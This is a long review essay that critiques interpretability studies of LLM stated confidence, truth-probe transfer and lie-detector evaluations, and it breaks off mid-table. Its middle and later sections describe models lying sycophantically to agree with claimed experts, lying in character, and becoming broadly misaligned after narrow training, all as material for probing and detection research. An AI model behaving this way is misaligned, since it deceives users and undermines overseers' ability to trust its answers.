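In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) finds that a model's stated confidence predicts its later behaviour better than it predicts whether its answer is correct. In the first phase of the experiment, a model answers a question and then, in a separate prompt, rates its confidence in that answer, either by choosing one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or by giving a number from 0 to 100. In the second phase, the model sees the question and its answer again and chooses whether to *commit*, in which case a fictitious user will see the answer, or abstain, which counts as "I don't know". The prompts in the first phase don't mention this choice.

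The four models that answered without written reasoning, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B, were given multiple-choice questions from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and MMLU-Pro, a set of harder exam questions. Kumaran also measured the evidence for each answer by computing the calibrated probability of the chosen option. The raw probabilities were far too extreme, so he divided the log-probabilities by a constant fitted on other questions, between 3.4 and 7.8 depending on the model and benchmark. Dividing by 5 turns odds of 148 to 1 into about 2.7 to 1.

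For each measure of confidence, he then calculated the *decision–truth gap*:

$$\Delta_{DT} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

If low ratings predict abstention with an AUROC of 0.75 and wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.60, the gap is +0.15. The table gives the ranges over the eight combinations of model and benchmark.

| Measure | AUROC for correctness | Gap | Median gap |
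|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence label | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Confidence number | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Calibrated probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 |

The median for the number excludes Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, which answered "100" nearly every time. Across four reasoning models and four benchmarks, the gap for the label was positive in 15 of 16 cases, with a median of +0.16. The calibrated probability is harder to define for these models because their answer is often fixed before they write it. In four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compute it, stated confidence predicted correctness better than the calibrated probability did.

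Some of the difference may come from the prompts. In the confidence and abstention prompts, the model sees the question again with its earlier answer and evaluates that answer, while the calibrated probability comes from the prompt in which the model chose the answer. Confidence and abstention might agree simply because both involve evaluating the same answer again. The probability of "True" in Kadavath and colleagues' self-judgement prompt would be a good comparison, since it also comes from evaluating an earlier answer but involves no confidence rating. If it shows the same difference from the calibrated probability, the difference isn't specific to stated confidence.

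A model's stated confidence can also differ between a label and a number. On SimpleQA, the correlation between GPT-4o's confidence label and its numeric confidence was 0.51, the same as between its numeric confidence and the calibrated probability.

### Two explanations of the gap

A positive gap doesn't by itself show that stated confidence reflects anything besides an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model abstains exactly when its stated confidence is below 60%. Stated confidence then predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. If it predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.65, the gap is +0.35, even if the confidence is an honest but poor estimate.

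Kumaran formulates two accounts. Let $z_T$ be the model's internal evidence that its answer is true, let *n* be noise, and let $z_D$ be a tendency to commit that has no relation to the truth:

$$\text{Account 1:}\quad \text{VC} = z_T + n \qquad\qquad \text{Account 2:}\quad \text{VC} = z_T + z_D$$

VC is the stated ("verbal") confidence. In both accounts, the model abstains when VC falls below a threshold. To decide between them, he used the calibrated probability as a stand-in for $z_T$, predicted stated confidence from it with a linear regression, and kept the residual, the part the regression didn't explain. He argues that under Account 1 the residual is pure noise and should predict neither correctness nor abstention. Under Account 2, it should still predict abstention.

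When Kumaran removed the calibrated probability from stated confidence, the residual predicted abstention in all eight cases (median AUROC 0.64, range 0.54 to 0.77), but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance. When Kumaran instead removed stated confidence from the calibrated probability, the residual still predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63). In most cases, stated confidence kept much of its power to predict abstention after Kumaran also controlled for correctness and question difficulty.

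These results fit Account 2, but they also fit Account 1 as he states it, because Account 1 applies its threshold to VC, which includes the noise. If two answers have the same evidence, 0.6, and noise of +0.1 and −0.1, their VCs are 0.7 and 0.5. With a threshold of 0.6, the model commits to the first answer and abstains from the second. The residuals, +0.1 and −0.1, then predict the decision perfectly but carry no information about whether the answers are correct. The residual would fail to predict abstention only if the noise entered when the model wrote its rating and had no effect on the decision.

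The test rules out one simple account, in which stated confidence is evidence for the answer plus reporting error. Something unrelated to correctness affects both the rating and the decision, even though the model gives them in separate prompts. We can't tell from the residuals whether it is noise in the model's self-assessment or a tendency to commit.

Kumaran puts some weight on the cases where the residual's AUROC for correctness fell below 0.5, so that lower residual confidence went with more correct answers. This can be a by-product of the subtraction. Suppose that stated confidence is some quantity *c* with no relation to the truth, and that the calibrated probability is *c* + *t*, where *t* does track the truth. If *c* and *t* are independent and vary equally, the regression slope is 0.5, and the residual is

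$$c - 0.5\,(c + t) = 0.5c - 0.5t$$

It falls as *t* rises, so it predicts correctness backwards, although stated confidence itself contained nothing about correctness in either direction.

### A decision that is readable before the question

Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4's activations at the token just after its answer, before the model had seen the abstention prompt. A probe at layer 38 predicted the later decision on whether to abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while the best probe for correctness reached about 0.66. In Gemma 3 the figures were 0.95 and 0.64. At the end of the question, the probes on Gemma 4 reached only 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness.

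The decision is impressively easy to read in advance. The comparison with correctness is less informative because correctness also depends on the world, which is also why refusals were easier to predict than errors on ConfabQA. The rise from 0.68 to 0.94 doesn't show that the signal arises from answering. The earlier token comes before the list of options, and a model may become ready to abstain when it reads four options that all look wrong.

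The scores along the decision direction formed two clusters, and the smaller one held 15.7% of cases, close to the 15.3% on which Gemma 4 abstained. A graded estimate of the chance of being right would not usually split into two clusters, so the signal seems closer to a verdict on the answer. That verdict could still be a judgement about the facts, such as "none of these options is right".

To test whether this state affects behaviour, Kumaran computed one direction from the answers with the highest and lowest stated confidence, and another from those with the highest and lowest calibrated probability. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.35 to 0.48 in layers 31 to 40 of Gemma 4. He removed the overlap from the stated-confidence direction, scaled the result to 12% of the activation's length, and added it to the activation at the last token of the abstention prompt on 200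 new questions. Gemma 4 abstained more when pushed towards low confidence and only slightly less when pushed towards high confidence, perhaps because it rarely abstained to begin with. Adding the part of the calibrated-probability direction that doesn't overlap with stated confidence also changed how often it abstained.

The two pushes had opposite effects, so it is unlikely that steering merely disrupted the model, though Kumaran describes no comparison with random directions. The result suggests that something related to stated confidence, beyond the estimated direction for answer evidence, plays a causal role. But the subtraction removes only that one direction, and the model may also represent answer evidence in others.

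He did not repeat the experiment on Gemma 3. The two directions had a cosine of about 0.80 there, compared with 0.04 in Qwen2.5-7B, so little would have remained after the subtraction. *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* also suggests overlap. It takes directions for uncertainty in the answer's token probabilities, tests them on stated confidence and on decisions to delegate, and finds evidence that the model reuses a representation.

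### What commitment is

By "commitment", Kumaran means the model's disposition to stand behind its answer, which he measures by whether it lets a user see it. An epistemic state is one ingredient of this. Suppose that showing a correct answer gains *g*, showing a wrong one costs *ℓ*, and abstaining is worth nothing. If the model thinks its answer has a probability *p* of being right, it should commit when

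$$p\,g - (1-p)\,\ell > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{\ell}{g+\ell}$$

If a wrong answer is penalized as much as a correct answer is rewarded, the threshold for committing to an answer is a probability of 0.5. If the penalty is three times the reward, the threshold is 0.75. A model that gives its answer a probability of 0.6 should therefore commit in the first case and abstain in the second, even though its belief is the same. Commitment is a readiness to act that depends on both the model's epistemic state and the threshold, which is a policy about expression.

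In Kumaran's data, a model's decision to abstain reflects some information about its answer, but it also depends on the prompt's wording. In all eight cases, the models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points. The usual abstention prompt included a warning to be careful and a note that some questions have no correct option. Without these, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, although its answers were the same.

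A direction that predicts commitment could track the assessment, the threshold or the final decision. To find out which, the researcher can vary the penalty for errors stated at the start of the prompt, keep the question and answer fixed, and record the activation after the answer. If changing the penalty changes the decision but not the score along the direction, the direction probably tracks the model's assessment. If the score changes with the decision, that suggests the direction tracks readiness to commit. This test resembles the one for telling beliefs from acceptances.

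The direction that followed self-judgement in Lu's experiment would be a good candidate for it, since that direction may partly track how ready the model is to stand by an answer.

### Features defined by answer probabilities

When a paper's title mentions "uncertainty", it may mean weak evidence for the answer rather than low stated confidence. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) labelled multiple-choice questions by the entropy of the model's probabilities for the four options, and separately by whether the top option was right. Their "uncertain" answers are those with weak answer evidence, and neither label uses stated confidence.

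One study used sparse autoencoders to find features in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. A feature counted as an *uncertainty* feature if it was more active on uncertain correct answers than on confident correct ones, and as an *incorrectness* feature if it was more active on confident wrong answers than on confident correct ones. Features that passed both tests were called *confounded*. In Llama, 700 features passed only the uncertainty test, 255 passed only the incorrectness test, and 102 passed both.

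Switching off a single uncertainty feature could greatly reduce accuracy, by up to 10 points in Llama, while switching off incorrectness features had almost no effect. Patel and colleagues conclude that uncertainty and correctness are distinct phenomena inside the model.

The evidence for a separate group of incorrectness features is weak. The researchers tested thousands of features at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests, so some will have passed by chance. They also left out the middle half of the questions when ranked by entropy. When they included those questions and split the full set at the median, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features kept that label, and most of the others became confounded. This scheme calls a feature "pure" if it fails one of the tests, so a feature with a weak effect may stop counting as pure when there is more data.

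Their controls for the intervention were better. They chose features on one half of the questions and tested them on the other, checked that the autoencoder itself caused no change, and compared the results with those from switching off an equal number of random features that had passed the same screening. Switching off 55 confounded features raised Llama's accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and lowered its average entropy from 0.824 to 0.205. Switching off the random features had hardly any effect. In Gemma, accuracy rose by 0.2 percentage points, or about 14 of some 7,000 questions.

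Switching off the confounded features seems to have removed a lot of Llama's justified doubt and added only one point of accuracy, so Patel and colleagues' description of these features as harmful to the output is open to question. With the features off, Llama's entropy was 0.205, roughly what a model would have if it gave 95% to one option on every question, but it was right 63% of the time. Just three of the features, all from layer 18, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.787, close to the 0.805 of the output entropy.

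In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues traced and disabled parts of eight models and found instead that a model's uncertainty comes from the same parts that determine whether its answer is factual. The two results may be compatible, since one part of a network can contain many features, but together they give little support for separate mechanisms.

### Directions defined by words of doubt

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) started with 61 words of doubt ("ambiguous", "doubtful") and 348 words of certainty ("unquestionably") from published lists, and used no labels for the model's answers. For each word, they estimated the direction at an earlier layer that makes the model more disposed to produce it, using the average effect of small changes at that layer on the final layer. Subtracting the directions for certainty words from those for doubt words gave four directions,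 for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty.

If these directions tracked only the words a model is about to write, they should predict errors poorly. The researchers measured the four directions at the token where a model finishes its reasoning and combined them into one score. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers on four benchmarks when only responses of similar length are compared. Length alone scored 0.686 without this restriction and 0.524 with it.

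| Model | Counting doubt words | Four directions | Average token entropy | Directions and entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.521 | 0.663 | 0.661 | 0.684 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.544 | 0.667 | 0.689 | 0.710 |
| Magistral Small | 0.586 | 0.676 | 0.626 | 0.683 |

The directions do much better than counting doubt words in the reasoning. The combined score was as accurate on the 77% of Gemma 4's responses whose reasoning contained none of the doubt words as it was on the full set. Braun and colleagues also found little sign that the model was about to write one. When they decoded Gemma 4's activation at the end of its reasoning into likely words, a doubt word was among the top 100 in only 10% of responses, and the share was even lower for the other two models.

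They also lengthened the reasoning artificially by inserting up to 20,000 tokens of counting before the fixed answers to 24 easy questions. The score from the directions changed a little and then levelled off, while measures that sum or average over tokens changed much more.

This is decent evidence that a direction defined by expression can carry information about whether an answer is right. But the AUROCs are modest, and a direction can be related to doubt without tracking the model's own doubt. In another experiment, the researchers compared prompts that differed in one detail, such as whether a kitten weighs 9 kilograms or 4. The difference in activations decoded to words like "dubious" and "suspicious", at up to twice the strength found for random directions. However, a model could represent the claim about the kitten as dubious while being quite sure that it is.

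The same ambiguity appears when Qwen3.5 is asked whether Hamlet was left-handed. It replies that Shakespeare never specifies this, and the directions indicate missing information at the word "specifies". The information is missing from the play, and the model may have no doubt about that. Such questions are useful conflict cases because the model gives a certain answer about an uncertain subject.

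## Testing the direction on new sentence forms, tasks and personas

Conflict cases can only separate interpretations that the researcher has thought of. She can also freeze the probe and apply it to material unlike its training data, which may expose an interpretation she never considered. If a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" also separates true from false statements about Spanish vocabulary, its success can't depend on anything specific to cities. But the property that transfers may not be truth. Lu's directions transferred between mathematics and films, yet they mostly tracked the model's judgement of its own answers.

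### What a transfer score measures

Suppose again that each property has its own direction of length one, all at right angles. True and false statements differ on average by $\Delta_i$ in property *i* in the training data and by $\Delta'_i$ in the new data. A difference in means from the training data then puts the new true statements ahead of the new false ones by

$$\sum_i \Delta_i\,\Delta'_i$$

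Suppose true and false statements about cities differ by 1 in truth and by 2 in *association*, meaning how closely the model links the two things named (Paris and France, as opposed to Paris and Australia). A probe uses these differences as its weights. If statements about Spanish vocabulary differ in the same way, the probe scores the true ones 1 + 4 = 5 points higher than the false ones, and 4 of those points come from association. In negated sentences, the association difference changes sign, because "Paris is not in Australia" is true and "Paris is not in France" is false. The gap becomes 1 − 4 = −3, so the probe scores false statements above true ones. Testing more topics in the original sentence form would not reveal this problem.

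A drop in the score is ambiguous too, because the new data may contain less to find. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies. On a different kind of data, the share of variance that a probe explained fell from 64% to 40%, but the most that any predictor could have explained also fell, from 82% to 47%. Garg measures how far a probe gets from a *floor*, the share that simple inputs already predict, to this ceiling. By that measure, the probe did about as well on the new data (82% of the range) as it had before (78%).

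For a transfer test, the baseline should be the score of a text classifier trained and tested on the same data as the probe. This score need not be near 0.5. For example, a classifier trained on "*x* is larger than *y*" can learn that true sentences start with the bigger number, and would then be wrong about nearly every sentence of the form "*x* is smaller than *y*".

### Sentences with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann found a reversal of this kind in probes trained only on affirmative sentences, which did worse than guessing on negated scientific facts. Adding the affirmative version of every test fact to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies, raised accuracy to only a little above chance.

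Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that the problem depends on the model and the layer. They wrote simple, unambiguous statements in fixed templates and studied LLaMA-2 models with up to 70 billion parameters. To choose which activations to study, they took a prompt that ended with the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and copied in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Copying at the statement's last word or its full stop moved the model's output towards "TRUE", so they used those positions.

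In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the axis from false to true for statements about cities pointed in the opposite direction from the axis for their negations. The two axes were at right angles in later layers and aligned in still later ones. The axes for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposed in the 13B model but aligned in the 70B model. Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models and earlier layers may represent something like "close association", and that truth emerges as a more abstract property with scale. Negation can also help distinguish truth from likelihood. The log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave a statement correlated with its truth at 0.85 for cities and −0.63 for negated cities.

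*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) tracked the change across every layer of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on plain facts was nearly perfect on other plain facts from layer 4 of 32 onward. On negated facts, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and recovered in the middle layers.

A model that Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 helps to explain this. It has a general truth direction **g** and a direction **a** whose sign flips when the sentence contains "not". Let *t* be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let *n* be 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Leaving out everything else,

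$$\mathbf{x} = t\,\mathbf{g} + t\,n\,\mathbf{a}$$

True and false statements then differ by 2(**g** + **a**) if they are affirmative and by 2(**g** − **a**) if they are negated. A difference in means from the affirmative ones gives the true negated statements a lead of

$$2(\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{a})\cdot 2(\mathbf{g}-\mathbf{a}) = 4\left(|\mathbf{g}|^2 - |\mathbf{a}|^2\right)$$

The ranking therefore reverses whenever **a** is longer than **g**. At layer 7, **a** explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and **g** about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%, and by the middle layers **g** explained more than **a**. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a general property of truth directions.

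They also write that the early probes mainly capture sentence polarity, which can't be quite right. None of the training sentences contained "not", so the probes had no difference in polarity to learn. The product *tn* is 1 exactly when the city and the country belong together, whether the sentence affirms or denies this. "Association", as Marks and Tegmark had suggested, better describes what the probes capture.

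*Represented but misread* (2026) describes two base models without chat training, OLMo 2 and Apertus, in the same way. Probes could recover the truth of every negated statement, but a probe trained on simple statements separated true from false ones with the wrong sign. The reversal therefore doesn't mean that the activations lack the truth. However, Apertus's own answers also tended to rank the negated statements backwards until fine-tuning corrected the ranking. The association direction may be closer to what this model relied on when answering, although the researchers did not test whether its answers followed that direction statement by statement.

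The surrounding prompt also affects the direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement, the probe directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to those for the bare statements, and transfer dropped sharply in some layers. Different wordings of the question gave very similar directions. They recorded the activation just before the model's answer, so a probe trained on the questions may partly detect that the model is about to answer "Yes".

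Other changes in wording seem to do less harm. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) finds that a change of register leaves the truth direction largely intact, although probes on medical questions fail under negation or a change of text collection.

### From statements to tasks

Suppose a statement lists five cities, among them Munich and Dortmund, and claims that exactly two of the five are German. To judge it, the model needs the same kind of fact as for the simple sentences, but it also has to count. In the experiments by Poulis and colleagues, a probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the activations contained information about truth that the transferred probe missed. The harder statements were also longer, which may explain part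 of the failure. A change of subject doesn't always prevent transfer, since a probe trained on single sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts about cities.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) draw a more sweeping conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They had models answer questions from seven benchmarks, including trivia, biology and mathematics, and trained probes to predict whether each answer was correct. The probes transferred among factual-recall benchmarks but mostly did poorly elsewhere. A probe trained on six benchmarks still did much worse on the seventh than one trained on the seventh itself, and no weighted sum of the directions from the six closed the gap.

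The evidence of poor transfer is convincing, but "orthogonal" overstates the geometry. Most cosines between the directions were below 0.5, but even a cosine of 0.3 would be a substantial overlap in a space of 3,584 dimensions. The labels also concern the models' own answers, and models make mistakes for different reasons in different tasks. They might fail to recall an obscure name in trivia, for example, or make a calculation error in mathematics. If correctness probes mostly detect difficulty or recall, they could fail to transfer even if the model represents truth the same way in every task.

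Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, reach a more optimistic conclusion from ready-made statements. For each of six topics, they trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B but succeeded on four in Llama 3.1 8B, five in the 70B model and all six in its chat version. Bao and colleagues infer that more capable models have more consistent truth directions. On one topic, a copy of the 8B model with random weights gave AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the probes don't create the direction by themselves.

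The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, partly because they judge transfer by different standards. Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer, while Azizian and colleagues compare each score with that of a probe trained on the target task. If that probe reaches 0.85, a transferred score of 0.65 is a success by Bao and colleagues' standard but a failure by Azizian and colleagues'. Bao and colleagues also tested only one layer per model. For Llama 3.1 8B they chose layer 12 or 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found **g** and **a** evenly matched. Transfer might have succeeded more often in the smaller model at a later layer, which would weaken the link between transfer and capability.

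Their probes did carry over from statements to question answering. Llama 3.1 8B answered 55.3% of TriviaQA questions correctly, and 64.1% of the answers that a probe accepted were correct. The probe accepted about 80% of the answers, so only about 20% of those it rejected were correct. It is therefore a useful filter, but the figures pool answers to different questions, so a probe that only detected hard questions could produce similar figures.

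### General and specific directions

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that both sides can be right, because activations contain some directions that separate true from false in every domain, others that do so in several, and others that do so in only one. A probe trained on one domain may combine several of these directions, so its failure in other domains doesn't show that a general direction is missing.

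They tested this on Llama 3.3 70B with definitions, empirical facts, logical claims, facts about fiction and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any of these transferred well to the others, but scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying:

- *Sycophantic lying*: the model answers a science or mathematics question, then changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise.
- *Expectation-inverted lying*: the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so the researchers label the true ones as lies.

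A single probe trained on all the domains did well on each one, and Ying and colleagues take this as confirmation that general directions exist.

A direction that separates true from false statements in several domains might only be a sum of domain-specific directions. Suppose that truth varies along (1, 0) for facts and along (0, 1) for logic. The direction (1, 1) then separates true from false in both domains, even though the model has no common representation of truth. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all their tasks did about as well as the sum of seven separately trained probes, which is much like this example. Good performance on a domain left out of training would be stronger evidence of a common representation, but they saw large drops in performance on such domains.

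A more basic difficulty is that true statements are labeled dishonest in the expectation-inverted lying dataset but honest in the ordinary datasets, so a direction that tracks only literal truth can't classify both correctly. The joint probe detects something closer to whether a statement suits what the user asked for, which is partly a matter of expression.

The sycophancy labels are doubtful for another reason. If a user with a doctorate in mathematics prefers a different answer, the model has some reason to change its mind, so a probe that doesn't flag the new answer as a lie may be correct. Ying and colleagues also found that probes trained on facts, definitions, logic and fiction transferred better to sycophancy in the base version (0.74) than in the chat version (0.62). They suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The gap could also arise because chat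 training makes models more willing to treat an expert's opinion as evidence.

To explain which probes transfer, Ying and colleagues used the *Mahalanobis cosine* to compare each probe with one trained on the test domain. It is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and its formula is the same as for accuracy and stated-confidence probes. It explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the plain cosine.

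Most of this near-perfect fit probably follows from how the measure works. A probe trained on the test domain classifies it almost perfectly there, so its scores are nearly a copy of the labels. The Mahalanobis cosine is then close to the correlation ρ between the transferred probe's scores and the labels. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread in two classes of equal size,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right)$$

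where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Correlations of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 give AUROCs of about 0.56, 0.79 and 0.97, which lie almost on a straight line. Computing the measure also requires labels from the test domain to train the second probe, and with those labels a researcher could measure the transfer directly. It is still a good reason not to infer separate representations from low plain cosines, as Azizian and colleagues did.

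Ying and colleagues found better evidence for the spectrum by erasing everything that a linear probe could use to classify truth in one domain, then training new probes on the other domains. The new probes still worked perfectly on their own domains but transferred to only some of the others, which suggests that some domains share directions that others don't. When the researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B, most domain-specific directions slightly raised its preference for correct answers over wrong ones, while the general direction slightly lowered it. One explanation they offer is that the general direction combines specific ones, and only the specific ones affect the output.

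The spectrum hypothesis only partly reconciles the two sets of results. It explains why poor transfer between two tasks doesn't rule out a shared direction. But it allows directions of every degree of generality, so almost any pattern of transfer would fit it. It also leaves open whether the most general directions represent truth.

### Why role-play makes belief labels doubtful

When a model playing a flat-earther writes that the Earth is flat, a researcher could label the statement a lie, a sincere claim or role-play. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that experimenters often choose between these labels without good evidence.

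One prompt in an honesty benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all was well but also described the agent's posture and "mask of professional calm", so it seems to have been writing fiction. A novelist who writes a lying character isn't trying to deceive the reader, so the usual label, "dishonest", may be wrong.

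A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very difficult to make Gemini give up this identity. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt changed the model's belief about itself. On the benchmark, by contrast, Gemini nearly always returned to its own identity when told to stop role-playing.

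Restricting the target to statements that the model "knows to be false" doesn't help much, because researchers usually test what a model knows in one context and assume it knows the same things in another. The Qwen example shows how that assumption can fail. So if a probe's score changes with the persona, the probe could be correctly detecting a changed belief or tracking what the character would say.

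### Do models believe what their characters say?

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied 10 historical figures and 5 typical characters from past eras. For each, they wrote 120 *era-believed* statements, which the character would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and 120 *era-false* statements on the same topics, which the character would have rejected. Both kinds are false today, so if a model has a fixed representation of present-day truth, there is no reason to expect a persona to affect them differently.

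In Llama 3.3 70B, a persona prompt raised the truth scores of era-believed statements relative to those of era-false ones for all 15 characters. But the absolute changes were small. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers raised the score of era-believed statements by only 0.05, to 0.43. So they already scored about 0.38 without the persona, perhaps because they sound plausible or because the model has read many texts that assert them.

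In behavioural tests, the researchers also placed a claim that people in the character's era believed in the model's own earlier reply, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The fine-tuned models defended the claim 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements that the character would have known. They often backed down while staying in character. When a new question depended on the claim, they reasoned from it 35% of the time. These results suggest that the models were mostly performing the character's beliefs.

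Deeper training had larger effects. Training the model on a written description of the character's outlook raised the probe score by 0.12 and the defence rate to 62%. *Emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training on harmful material makes a model broadly misaligned, raised the score by 0.28 on false statements about historical atrocities. These models defended false claims from a wider set of categories 56% of the time. These comparisons show that the probe and the behavioural tests can respond when more than the model's role has changed.

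The probe score and the model's defence of false claims don't always agree. Character training made the model defend false claims slightly more than emergent misalignment did, but raised the probe score less than half as much. Across individual statements, the correlation between the probe score and how readily the model defended the claim was only 0.21. Sturgeon and colleagues argue that the truth probe isn't just detecting what the character would say, because its direction is almost at right angles to that of a probe that separates era-believed from era-false statements (a cosine of −0.003). As with accuracy and stated confidence, a low cosine is only weak evidence of separation.

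### Default belief and false answers in character

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, avoid deciding whether a character's beliefs become the model's own. They define a model's *default belief* as the position that its ordinary assistant persona states consistently when it has no incentive to lie. A statement that contradicts this position counts as a lie even if it fits the character. They give a practical reason, which is that a false answer can mislead a user whatever the model's internal reason for writing it.

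To check the model's default belief, the researchers asked it each question five times with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." They discarded questions on which the assistant disagreed with the accepted answer. Default belief and truth therefore always match in their data, so the results can't show which of the two a probe tracks.

Three models answered about 100 questions for each of 15 characters, including a conspiracy theorist, a medieval physician and a party member from Orwell's *1984*. Half of the dataset's 8,916 responses come from the ordinary assistant. In the original data, every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a persona prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. For a stricter test, the researchers put the true and false answers after the same persona prompt.

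They also built three sets of conflict cases. In one, earlier examples reward wrong answers and so make them more *likely*. In another, the prompt describes a *persona's belief*, such as Nora privately believing that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to express it. The third sets truth against *compliance* with an instruction. For example, if the instruction is to put the answer in square brackets, the right answer, "(13)", violates it, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. The table shows AUROCs for truth in Llama 3.3 70B.

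| Training data for the probe | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against likelihood | Truth against persona's belief | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts as plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
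| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Facts in chat format and instructed wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probe trained on replies to "Did you lie?" shows why the shared prompt matters. It scores as well as the others on the original data but falls well below chance when the prompt no longer reveals the answer. On compliance, every earlier probe ranks truth and falsehood in reverse, except one built from a single question and answer, which tends to reverse them elsewhere. As with Lu's reversals, the probes may still contain information about truth, but compliance outweighs it.

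The last row is the researchers' own probe. Its training data includes questions for which the prompt demands the wrong answer, so truth conflicts with both compliance and likelihood. The researchers acknowledge that its perfect scores on those two tests are therefore unsurprising. The persona results are more impressive because the probe never trained on these characters. It scored at least 0.900 in all three models, on both the original and the shared prompts.

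Even with a shared prompt, the true and false answers also differ in style, because the assistant gave the true ones and the character gave the false ones. In one pair, the assistant cites "overwhelming evidence and expert consensus" that the Moon landing was real, while the conspiracy theorist writes that it's "obvious" the government faked it. A probe could partly respond to the careful tone. Researchers could test this by having the character's voice state the truth and the assistant's voice state the falsehood.

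The conflict cases test only for known rivals, and there may be other confounds. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three sets of these cases but scored only 0.171 with the shared persona prompt.

### When the probe moves with the persona

A probe meant to measure the model's default belief has failed by definition if its output shifts toward the flat-earther's claims. If the probe is meant to measure what the model believes in the current context, that shift could be correct, and a probe whose output never shifts could be missing a real change.

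To find out what the probe follows, the researcher can vary the character's belief and its speech separately. For the statement "The Earth is flat", the possible labels are:

| Character | Default belief | Character's belief | What the character says |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frank flat-earther | False | True | True |
| A flat-earther who has to teach the official syllabus | False | True | False |
| A frank geographer | False | False | False |
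| A geographer paid to promote a flat Earth | False | False | True |

The probe tracks what the character believes if the score rises for both flat-earthers, and what the character says if it rises for the frank flat-earther and the paid geographer. A direction for default belief should give the statement a low score in all four cases.

If the probe's score follows the character's belief, the model may have adopted that belief, or it may only be representing what the character believes. The behavioural tests can help distinguish these explanations. If the model's own belief has changed, it should defend the claim when challenged, rely on it in a practical task and keep it after being told to stop role-playing. If it drops the claim at once, the probe was probably detecting what the character believes.

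### An order for the tests

The researcher should start with the tests that take the least work, since a direction that fails on new facts isn't worth testing on personas. She should keep the original probe fixed throughout, and also train a new one on each test set to check whether a probe can find the distinction there at all. The table is for a truth direction. For an uncertainty direction, she would replace "true" and "false" with "usually wrong" and "usually right", and choose sentence forms in which familiarity and difficulty conflict with the target.

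| Test | If the frozen probe still works | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New facts in the same template | It has not just memorised examples | It may have memorised names or answers |
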